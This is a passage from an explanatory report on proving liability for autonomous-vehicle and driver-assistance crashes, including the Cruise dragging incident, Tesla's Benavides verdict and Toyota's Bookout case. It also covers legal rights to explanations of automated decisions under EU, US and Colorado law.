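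Exponent ruled out the unsteady labelling as a contributor to this second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as if it were a person, so a perfect "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A claimant would need little more than that for the injuries caused by the drag, though she would need medical evidence to separate them from those caused by the Nissan and the first impact.

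### A crash without a malfunction

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash. In Koopman's reading, the system still had "functional insufficiencies", a safety engineering term for a design that works as specified but isn't good enough for the situation. The car was not programmed to handle a pedestrian who disappears from tracking just after a collision a few feet away, and it did not wait for a remote operator before moving.

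Under product liability law, Exponent's finding makes a manufacturing defect less likely but does nothing to rule out a design defect. The mislabelled map falls between the two, because the error was in the data rather than a broken part, but nobody intended the map to be wrong.

Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the car as a highly capable machine when it accelerates on a confident prediction, as an immature one when it loses track of the woman, and as an ordinary human when judging how fast it should have braked. This is a fair complaint about the reasoning, but it does not show which standard a court should use. Cruise employees had called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman answers that designers need a method for finding hazards because their own sense of what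 is reasonable will miss some.

Outsiders can't tell how much of what remains unexplained is due to complexity. Cruise blacked out whole pages of Exponent's analysis, including most of the description of perception and much of the account of what the software computed after the impact. In his blog post *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the company even concealed the number of cameras on the car, and he describes Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants". Exponent says that it relied on data from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. A claimant could use discovery to obtain the redacted information, but it might not explain the network's outputs.

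Cruise says it has updated the software to address the underlying problems. It evidently did this without publishing an explanation of why each network behaved as it did, and perhaps without having one.

### What the car records and the company reports

Almost everything in the Tempe timeline came from Uber's development log. Federal guidance at the time listed data recording among twelve safety topics for developers to consider, but the guidance was voluntary. The family of someone hit by another company's car might have had much less evidence.

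Most cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings such as speed, braking and seat-belt use around a crash. American regulations specify what a recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one. The long-standing requirement is five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings per second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, adopted a requirement of 20 seconds at ten readings per second, originally due to start in September 2027. The longer recording would cover the whole approach to either crash, but it would not include any labels or predicted paths.

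A recorder may also fail to register a collision with a pedestrian. In Tempe, the threshold for a sudden deceleration in Volvo's air-bag module was a loss of 7 mph within one second. Hitting the woman barely slowed the SUV, which was still going 37 mph 0.7 seconds later. The module was triggered only after 1.7 seconds, when a function meant to detect a car running off the road responded to the jolting. The factory systems stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data, which investigators used mainly to check the speeds in Uber's log.

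For automated driving, UN Regulation 157 on lane-keeping systems requires a second device, a data storage system. It records, with time stamps, when the driving system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a serious failure. These records can settle whether the human or the system was driving, which is often the first thing in dispute, but they can't show how the system classified a pedestrian. The broader UN rules of June 2026 require driverless vehicles to store safety-relevant data, but the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and no general federal rule there requires robotaxis to keep records of how they classified objects.

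In the United States, an order first issued in 2021 instead requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA if they involve automated driving systems or the more capable kinds of driver assistance. Since an amendment in 2025, companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes, and they report less serious ones involving automated driving monthly. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from July 2026. By Waymo's account, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a stationary Waymo. Waymo reported the crash because the cyclist went to hospital. Another driver knocking something into a robotaxi's path is evidently a realistic scenario.

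These reports help with counting crashes and spotting patterns, but they explain little. The company writes the narrative, and the public version omits the day and the street. A September 2026 report on a rear-end collision in Atlanta, also reproduced by The Machine Record, states that the Waymo was stationary at a red light with automated driving engaged. It includes nothing about what the software detected.

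The more serious problem in the Cruise crash was incomplete disclosure. More than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel, but the company's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA did not mention it. The 30-day report did, and accompanied a recall of 950 vehicles. In meetings with officials, Cruise had tried to let a full video "speak for itself", but the internet connection sometimes failed. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But California's motor vehicle department accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging and suspended its driverless permits, a decision that did not depend on any theory of neural networks.

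### Waymo and Tesla under investigation

The most informative recent federal inquiries examine patterns of behaviour across a fleet. Waymo's robotaxis had been driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrected software by 17 November 2025, and it issued a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. According to the Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency stated that most of the reported incidents happened after the November 2025 deployment date. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing.

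This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have helped, because the count isn't adjusted for the additional miles the cars drove or for closer public scrutiny. The pattern would still be powerful evidence in a liability case. If a Waymo now hit a child getting off a bus, the company could hardly call the crash unforeseeable, whatever the reason the network failed to stop.

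Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars' behavior on the road was again the evidence of a defect.

The Tesla inquiries mostly concern driver assistance, so investigators also have to establish what the human was doing. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas with the system Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Proof that the car ran a red light helps a claimant, because the traffic code already sets the standard of conduct. But the driver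 was supposed to be supervising, so that proof doesn't settle how to divide the fault.

Sometimes investigators can use a car's log to rule out its software as the cause of a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that a driver-assistance system was in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Investigators can't rely on such a statement alone. In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported a finding that the human driver had taken over from the system. Pedal, steering and system-status data can show who was in control, provided someone preserves the data and hands them over. In the lawsuit over a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, the crash data became a subject of dispute.

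NHTSA can also close a case without a public explanation of the software. In July 2026 it ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing evidence that the braking posed little hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). That reason does not depend on what caused the cars to brake.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced another inquiry, an audit of the process and technical data behind Tesla's declaration that its Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Tesla put a small number of these cars into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody will be able to argue after a crash that the occupant should have braked.

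### Has explanation become harder?

Investigators have been able to explain at least which stage of the driving system failed. In the Tempe crash, engineers had written the rule that discarded a pedestrian's past positions, and the NTSB could state it in a sentence. By 2023, Cruise was predicting movement with what Exponent calls an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model. The phrase describes only the prediction stage, since the car still had separate perception and planning stages. Exponent could read the predicted paths from the log, but the public version of its analysis does not explain how the model arrived at them. The car's dragging of a pedestrian was easier to explain because fixed rules made it pull over after a side impact.

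In a pure end-to-end car, a fault like the one in Tempe might consist of the model making poor use of what its cameras had recorded a second earlier, with no rule or list of changing labels to show it. To discover this, an investigator would have to rerun the crash with changes. That requires the original software and the full sensor recording, and an ordinary event data recorder holds neither.

Federal investigators do not seem to have published as detailed a reconstruction for any crash of an end-to-end car as they did for the Tempe crash, so estimates of how much harder these crashes will be to reconstruct are still partly guesswork. On the evidence so far, investigators of newer cars will depend more heavily on the manufacturer, which may be the only party that can run the model.

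## What have courts decided about driver-assistance crashes?

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury reached it although the claimants had never established why the car failed to brake. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers for more than a year that it did not have the most important recording of the crash, when it did. Most other lawsuits over driver assistance have ended in settlements, so conclusions about how courts treat these crashes depend more on *Benavides* than they should on a single case.

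### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

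The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the two sides agreed on much of what happened. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a message, but the reason was not recorded. McGee admitted that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's.

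McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then pursued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom threw out their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, but let a jury hear the claims of defective design and inadequate warning. In Florida, a design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The claimants argued four main points:

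| Argument | Claimants' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot should not have worked on this road | Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads; Cadillac's rival system already had location limits | Industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver |
| Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive | The car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months | Its monitoring matched similar systems of 2019, and no design is foolproof |
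| The car should have braked or sounded an alert | It had detected the obstacles | Emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one |
| The warnings were inadequate | They were in an electronic manual on the car's touchscreen | The display also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and McGee knew he was responsible |

The first two arguments don't require explaining any network. Tesla had written down where Autopilot was meant to work, and the car's logs recorded how McGee used it. If a driver ignored three warnings, the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but the driver could start a new "drive" by shifting into park and back into gear. McGee did this after an average of two and a half minutes. On the evening of the crash, the car had already locked him out of Autopilot once, and he was one warning away from a second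 lockout.

Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the claimants, proposed locking such drivers out for a week. Either McGee would have had no Autopilot that evening, or the threat of losing it would have made him more careful. Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed the pattern of earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that day. Bloom found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension.

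The weakest part of the claimants' case on causation was whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot, which depended on his behavior rather than the software and could not be tested. Moore and the claimants' other main expert, Mary Cummings, both conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. The claimants could prove causation without excluding that possibility, by showing that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries. Bloom thought their evidence was enough for a jury. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she gave weight to McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

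Opacity did complicate the argument about braking, because Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed to act for some other reason. The claimants' lawyers described the relationship between the systems as "opaque" and blamed "complex algorithms". This may have been a smaller problem than an unexplained neural network. Ordinary code usually determines which of two systems has priority over the brakes, and Tesla's engineers could probably have looked it up. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had turned off automatic braking. Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree, because he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down.

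### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla packages its camera images and other data into a "collision snapshot" and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn this into a video showing the objects the car detected and the path it was planning. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui recount how the claimants got the data for their case.

The car uploaded the snapshot shortly after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The claimants began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired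 a hacker known online as greentheonly. Working on a forensic copy, he found the data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

The claimants accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company or at least treat the defect as proved. She refused both requests in the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had withheld the data deliberately, and she ordered it to repay what the claimants had spent on recovering the data. They had the data three months before trial, so in her view the delay had cost them money but had not damaged their case.

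Electrek reports that in October 2025, in a separate wrongful-death lawsuit in a Florida state court, Judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had shown wilful or "deliberate disregard" for two orders to hand over evidence. Some reports have wrongly attributed this harsher finding to *Benavides*.

The jury in *Benavides* watched a replay made from the recovered data. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet per second, so the distances in the evidence convert as follows if the speed was constant:

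| Event | Distance from impact | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the claimants | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| The replay shows a detected vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot switched itself off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The replay shows a detected pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

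Both sides said the replay helped their case. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that it was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, for the claimants, said it showed that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The replay also showed the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

The detection times don't support either reading well. A driver reaching for the floor would struggle to look up, understand the scene and brake within 1.9 seconds, so an alert triggered by that detection would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. Tesla's argument is about the 1,000-foot view, which McGee had already admitted. An alert would have been more useful if the car had detected the stop sign or the end of the road before it detected the Tahoe.

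Automatic braking could have done more. With brakes like the hypothetical delivery van's, braking from 170 feet would have cut the impact speed to about 34 mph, and braking from 350 feet would have stopped the car with more than 100 feet to spare, so the radar reading may be better evidence than the video. But carmakers often filter out radar reflections from stationary objects, because signs and bridges produce so many of them and a car that braked for every one would also be dangerous. Proving that the car should have stopped when the radar detected an object therefore requires evidence about false alarms, which neither the snapshot nor the replay can provide.

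### The verdict

The jury deliberated for less than a day and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the trial concerned only strict liability. The jury could therefore award compensation without finding that Tesla was careless. For punitive damages, however, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the state of mind of Tesla's managers mattered a great deal.

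Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". The evidence included a video in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although Tesla had staged parts of the video and crashed a car while filming it. Two days before the crash in this case, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Tesla also did not reply to a 2017 NTSB recommendation that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

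The marketing is weaker evidence of what caused the crash itself. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's predictions, and he said that Musk had not influenced his purchase. He did think he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. Cummings believed that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers but had no study to support this. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but it amounts to many people when a company sells hundreds of thousands of cars.

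Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which of these arguments persuaded this one. The dispute over the missing snapshot may also have influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", and Tesla complained afterwards that it was irrelevant. If that person is right, Tesla lost partly because of how it handled the data, rather than because of what the data contained.

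### The appeal

Tesla asked for the verdict to be overturned, arguing among other things that the claimants' lawyers had misled the jury by improperly bringing up Musk, according to the Associated Press (2025). Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a web page that tracks the case, lists the appeal as pending.

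Tesla's supporters filed several briefs in July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: location limits, camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber adds that braking for off-road objects would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a crash like this.

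The claimants had answered much of this before trial. General Motors was limiting its Super Cruise system by location, so the technology existed, and Florida's alternative-design test does not require every rival to have adopted it. A location limit alone would not have stopped the car, but it would have left McGee steering by hand on a dark road, and Bloom accepted that a driver in that position has to pay more attention or soon leaves the lane. The Chamber's objection to automatic braking is stronger, because the claimants' experts never identified a car that would have braked in that situation.

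The punitive damages look most vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision about another fatal Autopilot crash. A Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in that case, partly because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry standards. The foundation also argues that because strict liability requires no fault, a jury allowed to award punitive damages may punish a company for an honest mistake. The claimants can reply that Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because of evidence about Tesla's conduct, not merely because the car was defective.

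The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the verdict stands, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes. That would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. If the court limited the damages but left the finding of a defect untouched, its decision would add little to the law on explaining software.

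### When the driver takes the blame

Tesla had won two earlier cases in 2023, when California juries rejected claims that Autopilot had caused a crash. In the first, a Los Angeles woman's car had swerved into a kerb, and jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers to stay in control. The second case was the first Autopilot trial over a death. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides*, however, the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the damages but did not make the victims less deserving of compensation.

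A recorded override may give Tesla a stronger defence. The family of a woman killed when a Tesla hit a house in Texas has sued both the driver and the company, alleging a defective design (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). But the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed the accelerator more lightly, so Autopilot kept steering. Pedal data can therefore matter more to a case than any analysis of the car's perception, though the family could still argue that a safer car would not have let the driver accelerate into a building.

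Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The case centred on where she had been looking and what was playing on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury weighed her inattention against Uber's decisions to delay braking and to put only one operator in each car. No civil court did so either, because Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

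Tesla has also settled cases that might have produced useful rulings. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company settled, on secret terms, a suit over the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman killed by a Tesla on an Arizona highway in 2023. She was directing traffic around an earlier accident caused by blinding sun glare. The car was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, and the crash prompted a federal investigation into whether glare, dust or fog could stop the system from detecting hazards or warning the driver in time. A trial might have tested whether a camera-based system with that weakness is defective.

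In September 2026 Tesla settled another case shortly before a jury could hear it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez had died in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck in California at about 70 mph. His family said he trusted Autopilot because of how Tesla and Musk had described it. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and had allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed. His ruling covered only what a jury could consider, so whether the marketing misled Mendoza remains undecided.

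Settlements make the remaining verdicts a poor sample of all the cases. A company that can choose which cases to fight will tend to fight those with a drunk or reckless driver and settle the others. Tesla's two wins are therefore weak evidence of how it would have done against the families who settled. *Benavides* went to trial because the claimants turned down what they called "a lot of money".

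### Liability without finding the exact fault

An older case shows how far a court can go when nobody can identify the exact software fault. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped up as she left a highway in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Long skid marks suggested she had been trying to stop. Toyota maintained she had pressed the wrong pedal.

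Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the source code for Toyota's electronic throttle, testified for the claimants. He told the jury that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could leave the throttle open by stopping the task that controlled it, and that the backup protections might not catch the failure. Koopman, the safety researcher who later criticised Waymo and Cruise, also testified that the software fell short of accepted practice. Neither could prove that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, because such an error would have left no trace. The jury still found Toyota liable in October 2013 and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

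The verdict came without written reasons, but Judge James Selna, a federal judge in California, had explained his reasoning in a similar Toyota case earlier that month. He allowed a claim under Georgia law to go to trial even though the experts could not identify the precise software error that had made the car accelerate. He held that a jury could infer a defect from the rest of the evidence.

Lawyers call the general rule behind such inferences the malfunction doctrine. In the American Law Institute's 1998 version, a court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the owner need not identify which part broke. The evidence in *Bookout* went a little further than this rule requires,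 since Barr could at least describe a fault capable of causing the acceleration.

The doctrine is harder to use when a driver is supposed to be supervising. Tesla could argue that a car that failed to stop for the Tahoe was working as designed, so there was no malfunction to support an inference. McGee's behaviour was also an obvious alternative cause. The inference is stronger when the car does something no designer would intend, such as swerving off an empty road while the driver is paying attention.

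Barr's kind of evidence would also be harder to find in a trained network. He could criticise how Toyota's programmers had written the code, but an expert on a network would have to criticise the training data and the tests. A single wrong output is weak evidence of a defect, because even a well-made network makes some mistakes. The delivery van's network missed one cyclist in 2,000 by day. A cyclist hit at noon could not easily argue that such a miss ordinarily happens because of a defect, unless she could show that a competently built network would miss far fewer cyclists.

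## When must a decision about a person be explained?

In a crash case, an explanation of the model is at most evidence of something else, such as carelessness or a defect. When a system decides about credit, work, benefits or a prison sentence, the law sometimes requires the explanation itself, and an organisation that cannot give one breaks the law even if its decision was correct. More often, people want reasons because they suspect another wrong, such as a mistake in their file or discrimination. The explanations that current law requires are short and in plain language, so they are fairly good at exposing mistakes but poor at exposing discrimination.

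### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase entitled people to an explanation of the individual decision or only to a general description of the system.

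The Court of Justice of the European Union first addressed who must provide the information. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a loan after a German credit agency gave the applicant a poor score. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

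A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month raised the question of what an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused the customer, whom the court calls CK, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she also needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

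In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. But the court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It suggested that the company might instead tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

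The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the score sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. But CK would struggle to enforce this alone. She can check whether her data are correct, but an explanation she can understand will usually be too short for her to recalculate the score.

The ruling bars Austria from applying a rule under which trade secrets normally defeated a customer's request for information. A company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A secrecy claim can therefore help the customer, because an independent body may then examine the model. A company that hands over a neat but inaccurate explanation might never face that check.

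A true counterfactual can also mislead. If the loan applicant described earlier had needed both fewer late payments and a higher income to be approved, a lender that varied one fact at a time could truthfully tell her that neither change would have altered the result.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, if an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

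The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. December 2027 is also the safer date to assume for Article 86, because the article depends on the same definition of a high-risk system as those duties. A lawyer could still argue that Article 86 already applies, since it is in a different chapter.

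### Credit refusals and public decisions in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has specific ones, the oldest of which concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this requirement. A later administration could abandon that guidance more easily than the regulation, but the regulation itself makes no exception for complex models.

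Lenders with opaque models often derive the reasons they give applicants from feature attributions. An applicant's letter might list "late payments" and "low income". She can check whether she paid late and dispute the record if she did not. But the regulation does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so the letter would look the same whether or not the model added an extra penalty for having both.

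When a public body makes the decision, the Constitution's guarantee of due process may apply. It generally entitles people to notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away their liberty or property. Courts have differed on how much of an algorithm people must be able to see.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because a Wisconsin judge had used COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that Rudin criticises. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that the court was satisfied because Loomis could see his scores and check the inputs, and earlier studies had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. The court required future reports containing a score to warn judges that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data and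 that nobody had validated them for Wisconsin's population. It also ruled that a score must not be the determining factor in a sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Cen and colleagues object that the court acknowledged these risks but gave Loomis no way to find out whether they had affected him. A defendant who sees only his inputs and score cannot tell whether his record raised the score or whether the model was a poor fit for people like him. The warning is meant to make the judge sceptical, but it does not indicate whether the score might be too high or too low.

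Teachers in Houston had more success challenging their school district, which used secret software to calculate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores, which could be wrong because of anything from a typing error to a fault in the code. The judge added that a court could stop the district from using the scores rather than force the software company to reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

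Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some recipients' budgets fell sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Once a court ordered disclosure, the recipients' lawyers could show that the state had built the formula from badly flawed data. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the system violated due process, and a settlement then required the state to develop a new one.

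The obstacle in all three cases was mainly secrecy. None of them decided what happens when an agency fully discloses a deep network that nobody can understand. The Houston ruling depended on whether teachers could verify their scores, and an expert with the model and the inputs could do that by rerunning the calculation, without understanding it. An agency could therefore satisfy that part of the ruling by disclosing an opaque model. The teacher would know that the software had worked as designed, but might still not know what to say in her defence.

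### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Musk's company xAI had sued, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request to block the law. A federal executive order in December 2025 also singled out the law, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned then that xAI's challenge might delay the new law, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

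The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation that used the software (the deployer) has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct false data, and can have a human reconsider the decision where commercially reasonable.

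The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give its reasons, but draft rules would. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the deployer to give specific principal reasons and, if the decision relied on a score, the score itself. In one example, a landlord demands a double deposit because software gave a tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. A deployer who could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be out of compliance, even if it admitted that it did not know them.

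The tenant would learn which records to check, but not why they added up to 82. The draft also lets deployers withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. Unlike the EU ruling, it does not require them to give the withheld information to a court or regulator, so a company would be better off claiming that an explanation would reveal trade secrets than that its system is too complex to explain.

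The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing later that month. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wanted the duties to start at least a year after the final rules. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this offer does not bind it later.

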